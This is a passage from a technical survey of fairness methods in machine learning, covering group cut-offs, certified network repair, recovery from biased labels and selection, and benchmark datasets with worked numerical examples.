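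The theorem about scores may explain this. Gradient boosting predicts very well on tables of data, so its scores are probably close to Bayes-optimal, and group cut-offs on such scores leave little to improve. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that other researchers have constructed counterexamples for some losses, but nothing like them appeared in these datasets.

Fairness methods may still be useful in training. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate unprocessed model came from gradient boosting combined with a fairness method. These methods apparently can produce better scores, perhaps because they use more computing time. Even then, the best way to meet the constraint was to replace that model's original cut-offs.

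The comparison is limited to error rates and tabular data. It does not cover statistical parity, nor does it cover images or text, where scores may be further from optimal. In it, the lender or employer can use race for every decision.

### Adjusting a model without using the attribute

US credit law forbids lenders to use attributes such as race in their decisions, according to Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*. The two researchers, who work at the lender Discover Financial Services, also point out that a lender often does not know the cut-off while it is developing a model. Their method adjusts the finished score with a correction that depends only on the features:

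new score = old score − Σ θⱼ × wⱼ(x).

Each wⱼ is a simple function, such as a small tree in a gradient-boosting model. Training adjusts the weights θⱼ to minimise the loss plus a penalty for disparity. Developers need the sensitive attribute to calculate the penalty, but not to score new applicants.

The penalty can be the average gap in acceptance rates over all possible cut-offs, which equals the optimal-transport distance between the groups' scores. In the earlier example of two groups of five test-takers, that distance was 17.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so the groups' pass rates would differ by 17.6 percentage points on average if the employer picked a cut-off at random.

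Because the correction is a simple sum, the lender can update the score and its explanations together. This matters because the lender has to tell applicants why they were rejected. It can also produce many versions with different levels of disparity without retraining the original model. The penalty does not guarantee any particular gap, so the lender has to measure the gap in each version and choose one. Features that stand in for group membership also partly serve the same purpose as the attribute in Hardt and colleagues' method.

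### Certified repair of neural networks

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method that, unlike those above, provides proofs about individual people's decisions. It uses a different kind of constraint, which requires a network to give a person the same prediction whatever their sex, race or age, if their other features stay the same.

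ProF starts with 100 people from the training data and calculates a range for every number inside the network. If one feature can lie between 0 and 8 and another between −1 and 1, for example, then the first plus six times the second lies between −6 and 14. Carrying such ranges through the network gives limits on its output for every variant of a person. The repair then has two stages:

1. It retrains all layers except the last to make these ranges narrower, using up to 500 training records to preserve accuracy.
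2. It finds the smallest change to the last layer that puts the whole output range for each of the 100 people on one side of the cut-off.

The second stage uses an optimisation program that returns a solution only if it satisfies every condition. Simple ranges are often too wide because they allow combinations of values that can never occur together. ProF therefore also tracks how the values depend on the original features, which allows smaller changes to the last layer.

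Ma and colleagues tested the ProF repair on nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Before the repair, changing the attribute could change the prediction for an average of 9.2% of the 100 people. ProF reduced this to zero every time, while three other methods left averages of 2.8% to 3.6%. Across the full datasets, ProF cut the share from 10.6% to 0.4%. Accuracy dropped by 2.3 points on average, and a repair took 18 seconds.

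The proof covers only the 100 people and their variants, while the improvement for everyone else is an experimental result. The constraint is weak, because a network that never receives the sensitive attribute satisfies it automatically, even if it rejects people by postcode. The constraint is most useful when an organisation gets a network from someone else and cannot retrain it without the attribute. A stricter version also requires the prediction to stay the same when another feature changes slightly, such as working hours by one hour a week. Deleting the attribute is not enough to satisfy that version, which ProF also met for all 100 people.

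### Comparing the routes

| Route | Access needed | Sensitive attribute needed for predictions? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or substitute constraint | Training data and the learning algorithm | No | Limits the substitute; the gap in decisions can be larger |
| Reductions | Training data and an algorithm that accepts weights | No | Average gap close to the bound, if the groups are large |
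| Group cut-offs | Scores, groups and labels for a sample | Yes | Meets the bound on the sample |
| Correction without the attribute | The finished model, and a sample with features, groups and labels | No | No set bound; developers choose among versions |
| Certified repair | The network's weights and a few hundred records | Only if the network already uses it | Proof for the chosen people and their variants |

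If an organisation is allowed to use the protected attribute for each decision, group cut-offs are the natural starting point, because they need little computation and no method in Cruz and Hardt's comparison beat them. If it isn't, reductions offer the strongest guarantee for groups, provided the organisation can retrain the model and accept some randomness in its decisions.

Guarantees about groups are weaker when samples are small. If a lender has records of 100 good risks in each group and approves 80% of them, the gap between the two approval rates has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Setting ε to 1 point would then limit the gap in the sample but provide little assurance about future applicants. The lender should at least measure the gap on people whose records it did not use to choose the cut-offs.

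### Equal error rates on the wrong labels

Larger samples do not help if the labels are wrong, and every method in this section that equalises error rates treats the recorded labels as correct. Zafar and colleagues see unreliable past decisions as a reason to consider statistical parity for hiring and lending.

The lender's table shows how far this can mislead. Suppose underwriters wrongly recorded a random 30 of group b's good risks as bad, so that the group really has 130 good risks and 70 bad ones. Those 30 people would then have the same spread of scores as the group's other good risks, with 12 scoring at least 700, 18 at least 650 and 24 at least 600.

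| Rule | Errors by recorded labels | Errors by true labels | Recorded gap among bad risks | True gap among bad risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 650 for everyone | 100 | 94 | 0 points | 17 points |
| Equal opportunity | 102 | 84 | 22 points | 6 points |
| Equalized odds | 120 | 114 | 0 points | 17 points |

Judged by the records, the lender's equal opportunity rule adds two errors, but it actually prevents ten. The rule that satisfies equalized odds exactly on the records approves 20% of the bad risks in group a and only 3% in group b, and it makes more errors than a single cut-off for everyone.

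## When a repair recovers the unbiased model

In the lender's table, enforcing equal opportunity on wrong labels prevented ten real errors. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that, under certain conditions, a model trained on biased data with this constraint makes exactly the same decisions as the best model for unbiased data. A constraint normally reduces accuracy because it rules out some models, possibly including the best one. When the data are biased, it may instead rule out bad models that training would otherwise select.

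### Two groups and two kinds of bias

Group B, the disadvantaged group, makes up a share r of the population, and group A makes up the rest. Each group has its own Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate rule for its members. Blum and Stangl assume that both classifiers accept the same share of their group and that each is wrong about a random share η of its group. The two groups therefore have equal base rates. The labels are still correct at this stage, and the classifiers err because some people's true labels differ from those predicted from their features.

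Two kinds of bias then affect the qualified members of group B. Each of them stays in the data with probability β (selection bias), and each one who stays gets a negative label with probability ν (label bias). Neither probability depends on the person's features.

Suppose η and β are both 1/3 and ν is zero. Out of 180 members of group B, the best rule accepts 90.

| Members of group B | Qualified | Unqualified | Qualified, in the data | Unqualified, in the data |
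|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule accepts | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Best rule rejects | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

Ordinary training on these data rejects everyone in group B, because even among those the best rule accepts, the unqualified now outnumber the qualified by 30 to 20. This happens whenever β is below η / (1 − η), which is 1/2 here. If the features predicted the labels perfectly, ordinary training could still work with most of the qualified people missing, because everyone left in the top row would have a positive label.

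### The recovery condition

Equal opportunity requires a model to approve qualified members of both groups at the same rate. A model that rejects everyone in group B approves none of its qualified members, so it must reject everyone in group A as well.

If group A is three times the size of group B, its best rule accepts 270 people, of whom 180 are qualified. Rejecting all of them would raise the errors in group A from 90 to 180. Rejecting the 50 people left in group B's top row would cut the recorded errors there from 30 to 20. In total the model would make 80 more errors, so training keeps the best rule. Blum and Stangl express this comparison as a condition for recovery:

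(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

With r = 0.25 and η = β = 1/3, the left side is 0.22, which is the 80 extra errors divided by the 360 people the best rules accept.

The condition fails when r = 0.4, η = 0.45 and β = 0.1, because the left side is then −0.10. Of every 1,000 people the best rules accept, 600 belong to group A, and rejecting them adds a net 60 errors. The other 400 belong to group B, but only 22 qualified and 180 unqualified people from this group remain in the data, so rejecting them removes a net 158 errors. The constrained model therefore rejects everyone in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity but is useless.

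When the data also has label bias, β(1 − 2ν) replaces β in the formula. The factor of 2 appears because each flipped label removes a positive and adds a negative. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, recovery works for any amount of bias that leaves some of the group's positives in place.

The proof has four steps:

1. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data, because random removals and flips leave a representative sample of group B's qualified people.
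2. Suppose another model accepts some people the best rule rejects and rejects some it accepts. Swapping them back can keep the approval rate among qualified people the same while reducing errors. With η = 1/3, dropping six people the best rule rejects loses two qualified ones, and taking three it accepts gains two.
3. After these swaps, the model is either too strict or too lenient by the same amount in both groups. Its error changes in a straight line with that amount, so the lowest error belongs to the best rule, to rejecting everyone or to accepting everyone.
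4. The condition above ensures that the best rule beats rejecting everyone. A similar condition rules out accepting everyone, and matters only if unqualified members of group B are missing too.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024) later proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The method recovers only the yes-or-no decisions. The model's probabilities can still be wrong, so a lender could not safely use them to set interest rates.

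### Why other repairs fail

Statistical parity fails when qualified people are missing from one group's data. Suppose half of group B's 100 members are qualified, the features identify them perfectly, and half of the qualified ones never enter the data. The best rule accepts 25 of the remaining 75 people, or 33%, compared with 50% in group A. To satisfy parity on these data, a model must accept unqualified people from group B or reject qualified people from group A.

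Favier and colleagues prove a more general version. If selection removes one group's positives and the features help predict the label, the unbiased model's average prediction for that group is too low on the biased data. A developer who closes that gap overcorrects and favours the group.

Label bias does not affect acceptance rates, so the best rule still satisfies parity on the biased data. Blum and Stangl say that parity is inadequate here too, but their counterexample covers only missing people. With label bias alone, Sharma and Deshpande's condition for parity reduces to the one for equal opportunity. In their theorem, they also claim that parity recovers the best rule when people are missing, which contradicts the example of the 75 people. The contradiction disappears if the developer measures acceptance rates in the original population.

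That distinction explains a result from simulations that Wick and colleagues published in 2019. Models with a penalty for disparity became more accurate on unbiased test data when the bias was in the labels, but overcorrected when the bias was in the selection. One version worked under both kinds of bias because it measured disparity on an unbiased, unlabeled sample. Favier and colleagues point out that such a sample avoids the distortion from selection. A lender could use a random sample of all its applicants, including those it rejected.

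Equalized odds has the opposite weakness. When qualified people are missing from the data, it recovers the unbiased model under the same condition as equal opportunity. It fails under label bias, because even a perfect model then seems to accept unqualified people in group B but none in group A.

Reweighting can correct either bias alone. Blum and Stangl give group B's positives enough weight that the group's mix of labels matches group A's, whereas Kamiran and Calders weight both groups to match the overall rate. In the example of 180 people, a weight of 3 makes the 20 qualified people in the top row count as 60 again, compared with 30 unqualified. Reweighting also succeeds where equal opportunity failed, because a weight of 10 makes 22 qualified people count as 220, compared with 180 unqualified.

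Reweighting fails when the two biases offset each other in the rate of positive labels. Suppose group B has 20 qualified and 60 unqualified members, and the features separate them perfectly. Two thirds of the unqualified people never enter the data, and staff mislabel half of the qualified people as unqualified. The data then contain 10 positives and 30 negatives, the same 25% positive rate as in group A, so an audit finds no gap and reweighting changes nothing. The best rule accepts all 20 qualified people, but 10 of them are labeled negative, so it makes as many errors on the data as a rule that rejects the whole group.

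If staff mislabel 11 qualified people instead of 10, the weights raise the nine remaining positives to a total of only 10.3, against 11 negatives, so the model rejects everyone in group B. The equal opportunity constraint still recovers the best rule unless group B makes up more than about 90% of the population.

### Can the data reveal which bias occurred?

All of these biases change the recorded probabilities without changing how people rank within their group. Sharma and Deshpande base their proofs on this, and Favier and colleagues conclude from it that correcting the scores amounts to choosing a different cut-off for each group. The right cut-offs cannot be determined from the biased data, so a constraint supplies this information by assuming that the groups are alike in some respect.

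The data can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. Favier and colleagues give a small example with 63 men and 37 women, which shows the method if we treat the shares as exact probabilities.

| Highest degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
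| Everyone | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Random label bias cannot have produced this gap if men and women are equally likely to be qualified. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have a positive label, so staff can have wrongly rejected at most a third of the qualified women. The women's true rate is then at most 27% divided by two thirds, or 41%. The men's true rate must be 71%, because random errors in their labels would have left no category at exactly 0% or 100%.

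Another explanation that fits the data is that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be qualified, but staff rejected a third of the qualified women at random. Women's rates would then be two thirds of men's at every level, as they are. The women's true rate would be 41%, so a correct repair would leave a gap of 31 points that comes from the difference in their degrees. Enforcing statistical parity would remove this gap too and take the model further from the truth.

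Under selection bias, women's odds, not their rates, would be the same fraction of men's at every level. But data of this kind can't refute the claim that the overall base rates are equal and selection caused the gap, because some pattern of selection can always produce the observed numbers.

These tests require accurate probabilities for every kind of person, and nine women with doctorates are far too few to estimate theirs. They also assume that the bias does not depend on a person's features. Even when an explanation passes the tests, a developer needs outside evidence, such as rechecked labels, to find out how strong the bias was.

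Favier and colleagues also tested several repairs on artificial data in which the groups had equal base rates. Adversarial training did best under label bias but overshot under selection bias, as the theory predicts. Reweighting did worse than expected even under selection bias. They suspect that the random forest they trained responds weakly to weights, so a repair that is right in theory can still work poorly with a particular algorithm.

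### How much data recovery takes

The theorems assume unlimited data. To see how much data a developer needs in practice, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated the model in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, with a minority of 20% and η = 0.4. They removed varying shares of the minority's positive examples, trained a seven-parameter model with equalized odds, and counted how often it agreed with the best rule on unbiased test data.

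Average agreement was 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training still did better when no more than 20% of the minority's positives were missing. Group cut-offs gave similar results to constrained training when the theorem's assumptions held.

This was a hard test, because even the best rule was wrong about 40% of people. When the features predict the label better, recovery may need less data, but ordinary training is also less likely to fail.

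### Unequal base rates and uneven errors

Unequal base rates cause more serious problems. In one simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, the best rules accepted 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and 40% of the minority's positives were missing. After training on 30,000 examples, the constrained model agreed with the best rule for only 42% of the minority, below the 50% expected from random coin tosses.

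This happens because the best rule itself violates the constraint. With η = 0.4, it accepts 86% of qualified people in the majority and 60% in the minority. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) describes how, in such cases, the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint moves its cut-off away from 1/2. That model can therefore decide some cases differently from the best rule, and more data cannot correct this.

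If base rates differ and the developers know the labelling error rates, the error model of Adriaensen and colleagues is better because it does not require the groups to be alike. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) adds that checking base rates in the training data is not enough, because base rates may differ among the people to whom an organisation later applies the model, and true labels may not exist for those people.

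Equal base rates are not sufficient either. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the best rules accept half of each group but are wrong about 40% of group A and 20% of group B. These rules accept 60% of the qualified people in group A and 80% in group B, so equal opportunity would again rule out the right model. This can easily happen if the features describe one group less accurately.

Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumption of uniform errors by letting the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds some δ below 1/2. They assume equal base rates and acceptance rates, and treat equal opportunity as a consequence. But the example of 60% and 80% shows that a developer has to check equal opportunity separately.

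For arbitrary data, they prove a more limited result using a rule that can abstain. If δ is 0.3, the rule decides only cases where the chance of a positive label is at most 30% or at least 70%. If this rule satisfies equal opportunity and the recovery conditions hold with δ in place of η, the constrained model agrees with the rule on every case the rule decides, but the result doesn't cover borderline applicants.

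They also study bias that repeats over time. Suppose r and η are both 0.4, and group B loses 40% of its remaining qualified members each time an organisation collects data from the previous round's survivors. After three rounds, 22% of them are left and the recovery condition still holds, with a value of 0.01, but it fails after the fourth round.

*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) studies training data that contain groups in the wrong proportions. The simplest constraint it considers requires equal error rates across groups. Suppose an ordinary model errs on 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and a constrained model errs on 18% of each. The constrained model makes fewer errors overall only if the majority is less than 60% of the population the model will serve. So the constraint can help when the training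 data greatly underrepresent the minority, and can do harm when they underrepresent it slightly.

They also show that enforcing a constraint can reduce accuracy even when the best rule satisfies it. Several models may satisfy the constraint, and the wrong one may fit the biased data best, as happened when the model rejected everyone in both groups.

### When entry into the data depends on features

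Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a model can satisfy equal opportunity on its training data and still violate it among the people it will be used on. They call the remaining violation residual unfairness. It arises when past decisions that depended on people's features determined who entered the data, as with selective labels in lending.

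Suppose groups a and b each contain 100 good borrowers, 60 with high credit scores and 40 with low ones. A lender approved everyone in group a. In group b, it approved everyone with a high score but only a quarter of those with low scores, so its records for group b contain 60 good borrowers with high scores and 10 with low ones.

| Rule | Group a, records | Group b, records | Group a, population | Group b, population |
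|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all high scores | 60 of 60 + 40 (60%) | 60 of 60 + 10 (86%) | 60% | 60% |
| Equal opportunity on the records | 60% | 42 of 70 (60%) | 60% | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Approving everyone with a high score treats good borrowers in both groups equally, but on the records it seems to favour group b because past screening of that group was harsher. If the lender corrects this apparent advantage by approving only 42 of group b's 60 good borrowers with high scores, it creates a disadvantage that the original rule did not have. Kallus and Zhou prove that this happens whenever past screening raised the scores of one group's recorded good borrowers and lowered the scores of the other's. It can also happen when screening raised scores in both groups, if the effect was stronger in one.

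They illustrate the problem with Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York programme under which police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011. They trained a model on the stop records to predict whether a search would find a weapon, then chose cut-offs so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. To estimate what the model would do across the city, they reweighted the records to match the population of each police precinct by race.

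| Group | Innocent people targeted, stop records | Innocent people targeted, city estimate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Enforcing equalized odds instead gave smaller differences, from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people. The city figures depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, people the police stopped resemble everyone else in their other features. Those features include the officer's reasons for suspicion, which exist only for people who were stopped. The true disparities could therefore be larger or smaller.

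The same weighting can correct the mistake. In the lending example, the lender approved one in four low-scoring applicants from group b, so each recorded borrower of that kind counts four times. The 10 borrowers become 40, and the original rule's approval rates are equal, as they should be. To use this repair, the lender needs to know the features of all its applicants. Among people with the same features and group, approval must also have been unrelated to whether they would repay. Under that assumption, selection does not change the chance of repayment for applicants with the same features and group, so ordinary training can still find the most accurate decisions. The mistake arises only when the lender measures or enforces the constraint on unweighted records.

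Kallus and Zhou also find that the ordinary adjustment works when entry into the data depends only on group membership. The recorded good borrowers are then a random sample of all good borrowers in their group, so equal opportunity on the records also holds in the population.

This reconciles the result with Blum and Stangl's theorem. The bias they study depends on the label as well as the group, but the people still recorded as qualified are a representative sample of the qualified people in their group. A developer who wants to rely on equal opportunity should therefore check whether this holds in their own data. It probably doesn't if prejudice mainly affected people from certain streets or with certain accents or occupations.

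The table shows which repair suits which bias. "Similar groups" means that the base rates are equal and the best rule is equally accurate for both groups.

| Bias | Suitable repair | Assumptions | Repair that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of one group missing at random | Equal opportunity, equalized odds, or reweighting to the other group's rate | Similar groups; the constraints also need the recovery condition | Statistical parity on the biased data |
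| Qualified members of one group mislabelled at random | Equal opportunity, statistical parity, or reweighting to the other group's rate | Similar groups; the constraints also need the recovery condition | Equalized odds |
| Both of these together | Equal opportunity | Similar groups and the recovery condition | Statistical parity, equalized odds or reweighting |
| Random mislabelling, with different base rates | Training through an error model | Known error rates that depend only on group and true label | Statistical parity |
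| Entry depends on recorded features | Weights that match the population, before measuring or enforcing a constraint | Known population features; entry unrelated to the label among similar people | Equal opportunity on unweighted records |
| Entry or mislabelling depends on unrecorded features | Rechecked labels or newly collected outcomes | Reliable assessors, or a random sample of the missing cases | Any constraint checked only on the records |

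## Testing whether a repair worked

A repair may or may not bring a model closer to the truth, depending on how the bias arose. Developers can rarely be sure how it arose, so they have to test the repaired model. The usual test compares its predictions with the recorded labels of people left out of the training data. If those labels are biased, a model that reproduces the bias will score higher than one that corrects it.

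### What parity costs on recorded labels

Kamiran and Calders calculated how much accuracy a model must lose, by this measure, to reach statistical parity. They start with a perfect classifier, which here means one that reproduces every recorded label. Changing one of its predictions adds an error, so in a dataset of n people accuracy falls by 1/n. If the person belongs to a group of n₁ people, the gap between the groups shrinks by 1/n₁. Changes in the smaller group are therefore the cheapest. With s for that group's share of the data, the smallest possible loss is

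loss of accuracy = s × reduction in the gap.

If the number of positive predictions must stay the same, each change in one group requires an opposite change in the other, and the loss in accuracy is 2 × s × (1 − s) × the reduction in the gap, where s is the smaller group's share of the records. In the Adult data, women make up 33% of the records and the gap is 19.6 points. Closing it lowers accuracy by at least 6.5 points, or 8.7 if the number of predicted high earners is fixed. For two groups of equal size, the loss is half the reduction with or without this constraint, so removing a 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 20 points.

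The ten job applicants from earlier show why this loss can mislead. Suppose the employer should have accepted the rejected woman with the highest score and rejected the accepted man with the lowest, but judged the other eight correctly.

| Model | Gap | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 40 points | 100% | 80% |
| Changes those two decisions | 0 points | 80% | 100% |

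Every changed label was wrong, but the repaired model still loses 20 points on the usual test.

An imperfect model loses less accuracy than a perfect one when developers change its predictions, because some of the changes correct its errors. Kamiran and Calders show that if a model is right 80% of the time and developers choose which predictions to change at random, the loss is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 times as large, or 12 points instead of 20. Changing the least certain predictions first reduces the loss further.

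The same arithmetic applies to true labels. If the true base rates of two equally sized groups differ by 40 points, enforcing parity lowers a perfect model's real accuracy by 20 points. So if accuracy on the records drops after a repair, the repair may have removed errors or added them, and developers need better labels to find out which.

### A dataset with guesses and real results

Developers can use a dual-label dataset to train a model on biased labels and test it against more trustworthy labels for the same people. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, by Lenders and Calders, presents a dataset of this kind, with volunteers' guesses and real exam results for 856 secondary-school pupils. Adriaensen and colleagues used it to test their error model.

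Lenders writes that each volunteer made these guesses by reading eight short profiles, each with a first name that revealed the pupil's sex, and ranking the pupils by expected performance. Some volunteers first saw examples of two boys with low marks and a girl with a high one, or statistics suggesting that absences and other risk factors harm boys more than girls. In a pilot study, the researchers had shown the same profiles with the sex swapped, and volunteers gave some of them lower marks when the pupil was a boy.

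In the version that Lenders uses for testing, the two lowest-ranked pupils in each set of eight get the label "fail" and the two highest-ranked get "pass". The other four keep their real results.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Actually passed | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Biased label is "pass" | 324 of 428 (76%) | 248 of 428 (58%) |
| Passed, but biased label is "fail" | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
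| Failed, but biased label is "pass" | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

Among pupils who drank a lot of alcohol, the biased labels wrongly marked 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys as failing. The errors still affected boys more overall, partly because 148 of these 191 pupils were boys. The volunteers marked pupils down for their behaviour as well as their sex, which violates the recovery theorems' assumption that errors are random.

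Lenders trained models on the biased labels with four repairs. Relabelling and reductions both brought the predicted pass rates of boys and girls closer together, but the models predicted the real results less accurately than models with no repair. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because the models predicted that more boys would pass, but not necessarily the boys who actually did. Both repairs would have looked effective if judged by the biased labels.

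*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on the same pupils. On the biased labels, accuracy fell as disparity fell, which is the usual trade-off. On the real results, accuracy rose as disparity fell, and the methods that had looked better on the biased labels did worse.

The two studies had different results on whether reducing disparity made models more accurate. They used different repairs and models, and Defrance and colleagues also compared pupils by their parents' education. But both found that the choice of test labels changes which methods look best.

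Even that finding rests on a small sample. A test set made up of a fifth of the records has about 171 pupils. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for overall accuracy and about 12 for the accuracy gap between boys and girls. Averaging over several random splits makes the results more stable but doesn't increase the number of pupils in the data.

The real results may also contain some bias. Lenders argues that they are fair because every pupil could take the exam and teachers usually mark to set criteria, but acknowledges that some families may have paid for private lessons. The dataset favours methods that enforce parity, because boys and girls actually passed at similar rates. A dataset whose true base rates differed between groups would be a harder test for these methods.

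### Adding known bias to real data

Researchers can also create a dual-label dataset by damaging data that they assume to be fair. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, did this with records of Portuguese school pupils and of students on two Open University courses. They chose these datasets because men and women, or boys and girls, had similar pass rates. They then added one kind of bias at a time, at increasing strength:

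- **Label bias.** They lowered the scores of one group, added some random noise, and applied the usual pass mark. On a scale from 0 to 20, a strength of 0.3 takes off three marks, so a boy who scored 12 gets 9 and fails.
- **Random selection.** They removed members of one group at random.
- **Self-selection.** They removed members of one group, mostly those with low scores, as when less qualified women are less likely than similarly qualified men to apply for a job.
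- **Malicious selection.** They removed people with positive labels from one group and people with negative labels from the other.

The researchers trained models on the damaged data, with and without eight repairs, and tested each model on damaged and undamaged records. Label bias distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not statistical parity. Self-selection and malicious selection distorted all five measures they used.

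Selection bias in a test set can make a fair model look biased. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, 50 of them qualified, but the test set leaves out 25 unqualified people from group A and 25 qualified people from group B. A perfect model accepts 50 of the 75 people left in group A and 25 of the 75 left in group B, a gap of 33 points, although it accepts both groups equally in the full population. Closing that gap would introduce a bias against group A. In the experiments, the best models under selection bias were those whose results on the biased test data were closest to the results with no repair.

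The table summarises how Legast and colleagues rated five of the repairs on undamaged test data. "Close to undamaged" means the results were near those of a model trained on the original data.

| Repair | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Helped | Close to undamaged | Close to undamaged |
| Relabelling training data | Helped | Did harm | Did harm |
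| Deleting the sensitive attribute | Helped | Close to undamaged | Close to undamaged |
| Changing uncertain predictions to reach parity | Close to undamaged | Did harm | Did harm |
| Adjusting predictions to reach equalized odds | No help | No help | No help |

Self-selection had removed the disadvantaged group's weakest members from the data, which raised the group's recorded pass rate. Relabelling made this distortion worse because it could only change that group's negative labels to positive and the other group's positive labels to negative.

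Deleting the attribute worked better here than in Kamiran and Calders' tests, where it often left the gap almost unchanged. Legast and colleagues say it worked because the original labels were nearly independent of sex, and they expect it to work less well when other features reveal the group. Equalized odds did poorly partly because the implementation adjusted yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. Cruz and Hardt got much better results by setting a separate score cut-off for each group.

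The researchers conclude that fairness and accuracy don't conflict when the test data is fair. Their choice of datasets makes this result likely, because closing the gap and recovering the original labels usually go together when base rates are almost equal. The experiments are better evidence for a different conclusion, that a repair can succeed against one kind of bias and fail against another.

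They also found that random selection had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller. The other kinds of selection did little damage to models trained on large datasets with informative features, unless the bias was extreme. When self-selection did harm models trained on the large datasets, leaving out the affected group worked at least as well as training on the original data. This supports Ceccon and colleagues' proposal to save scarce, high-quality data about a disadvantaged group for testing. They found that if a group's labels are biased, adding more of its records to the training data can make things worse for that group.

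A newer study, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), applies the same design to images. Researchers removed some of an object's pixels from the training labels, then trained models to mark which pixels belong to the object. They also used an audit method that looks for labels a model confidently contradicts. The audit showed the presence and direction of the bias much more clearly with clean labels, even when the bias was at its strongest. With the biased labels, the errors appeared to be of the opposite type. On one dataset, the repair that left the smallest gap depended on which of two common measures the researchers used for how well the marked areas overlap.

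### Strict limits and intersecting groups

Defrance and colleagues also tested the ten methods on five much larger datasets from a US census survey. They give the most detail on the dataset for predicting who has public health insurance, which has about 1.1 million records. They consider the survey data free of label bias but not of other biases. These tests mainly show whether a method can meet a given limit on disparity, and what is lost in doing so.

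They measure a violation by comparing each group's rate with the overall rate:

violation = the largest value of | group's rate / overall rate − 1 |.

If the overall rate is 40% and one group's rate is 30%, the violation is at least 0.25. The table shows an unrepaired model's violations, calculated from its scores.

| Groups compared | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| One advantaged and one disadvantaged group | 0.05 | 0.02 |
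| Groups by sex, age and race, each attribute separately | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Every combination of sex, age and race | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Violations for combinations of attributes can never be smaller than those for separate attributes because, for example, the rate for all women is an average of the rates for different groups of women.

Methods that repair the data had difficulty meeting the stricter limits. With only two groups, a relabelling method met even the strictest equal opportunity limit, 0.005, with no loss of AUC. When a limit applied to each of sex, age and race, it met none of the limits tested. A learned representation met some strict limits, but its AUC was only 63%, compared with 81% for the model with no repair. This is probably because these methods change the training data without checking how the changes affect the model's predictions, so some disparity can remain.

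The results also depend on whether an organisation uses scores or yes-or-no decisions. For decisions, only two methods kept the parity violation for each attribute within 0.10. Group cut-offs did so with 77.5% accuracy, close to the 78.8% of the model with no repair, while reductions had an accuracy of only 49.6%. But for scores, group cut-offs reduced the AUC to about 70%, partly because a yes-or-no output cannot rank the people it accepts. One training penalty designed for scores kept the AUC at 81% under every limit. An organisation should therefore test the output that its staff will use.

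### Flaws in the standard datasets

Many of the experiments described in earlier sections used Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, the three most popular datasets in this field. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, summarise the main criticisms:

| Dataset | Problems |
|---|---|
| Adult | Old and noisy data |
| COMPAS | Noisy data and label bias |
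| German Credit | Old and noisy data; coding mistakes make it impossible to recover people's sex |

Comparing men and women in the German Credit data is meaningless, however good the repair, but researchers can still compare age groups. If a repair lowers accuracy on COMPAS, this may be because its predictions match biased labels less closely, but no clean labels exist to check this.

The census datasets that Defrance and colleagues used are among the proposed replacements for Adult. They are newer and much larger but cover only the United States. The 2024 study looked for a European alternative in a catalogue of more than 200 datasets. Only 22 contained suitable tables with a favourable and an unfavourable outcome, and 14 of those came from the United States. The only European dataset that was both openly available and less than 25 years old was the Portuguese school data, which is also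 the basis for the dual-label dataset and some of the injected-bias experiments.

This dataset has almost no gap between boys and girls, so it has little sex bias to repair, which makes it useful to researchers who want to add a known bias. The gap between older and younger pupils is larger, but older pupils have often repeated a year, and past failure may be a legitimate reason to predict another.

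The same study shows how much the choice of dataset matters. It trained one type of constrained model on Adult, COMPAS and the school data, gradually tightening the parity constraint. On Adult, group disparities generally fell. On COMPAS, they grew at first and fell only at the strictest settings, where accuracy fell too. On the school data, the gaps between boys and girls in parity and equal opportunity were already small, and the constraint never reduced them.

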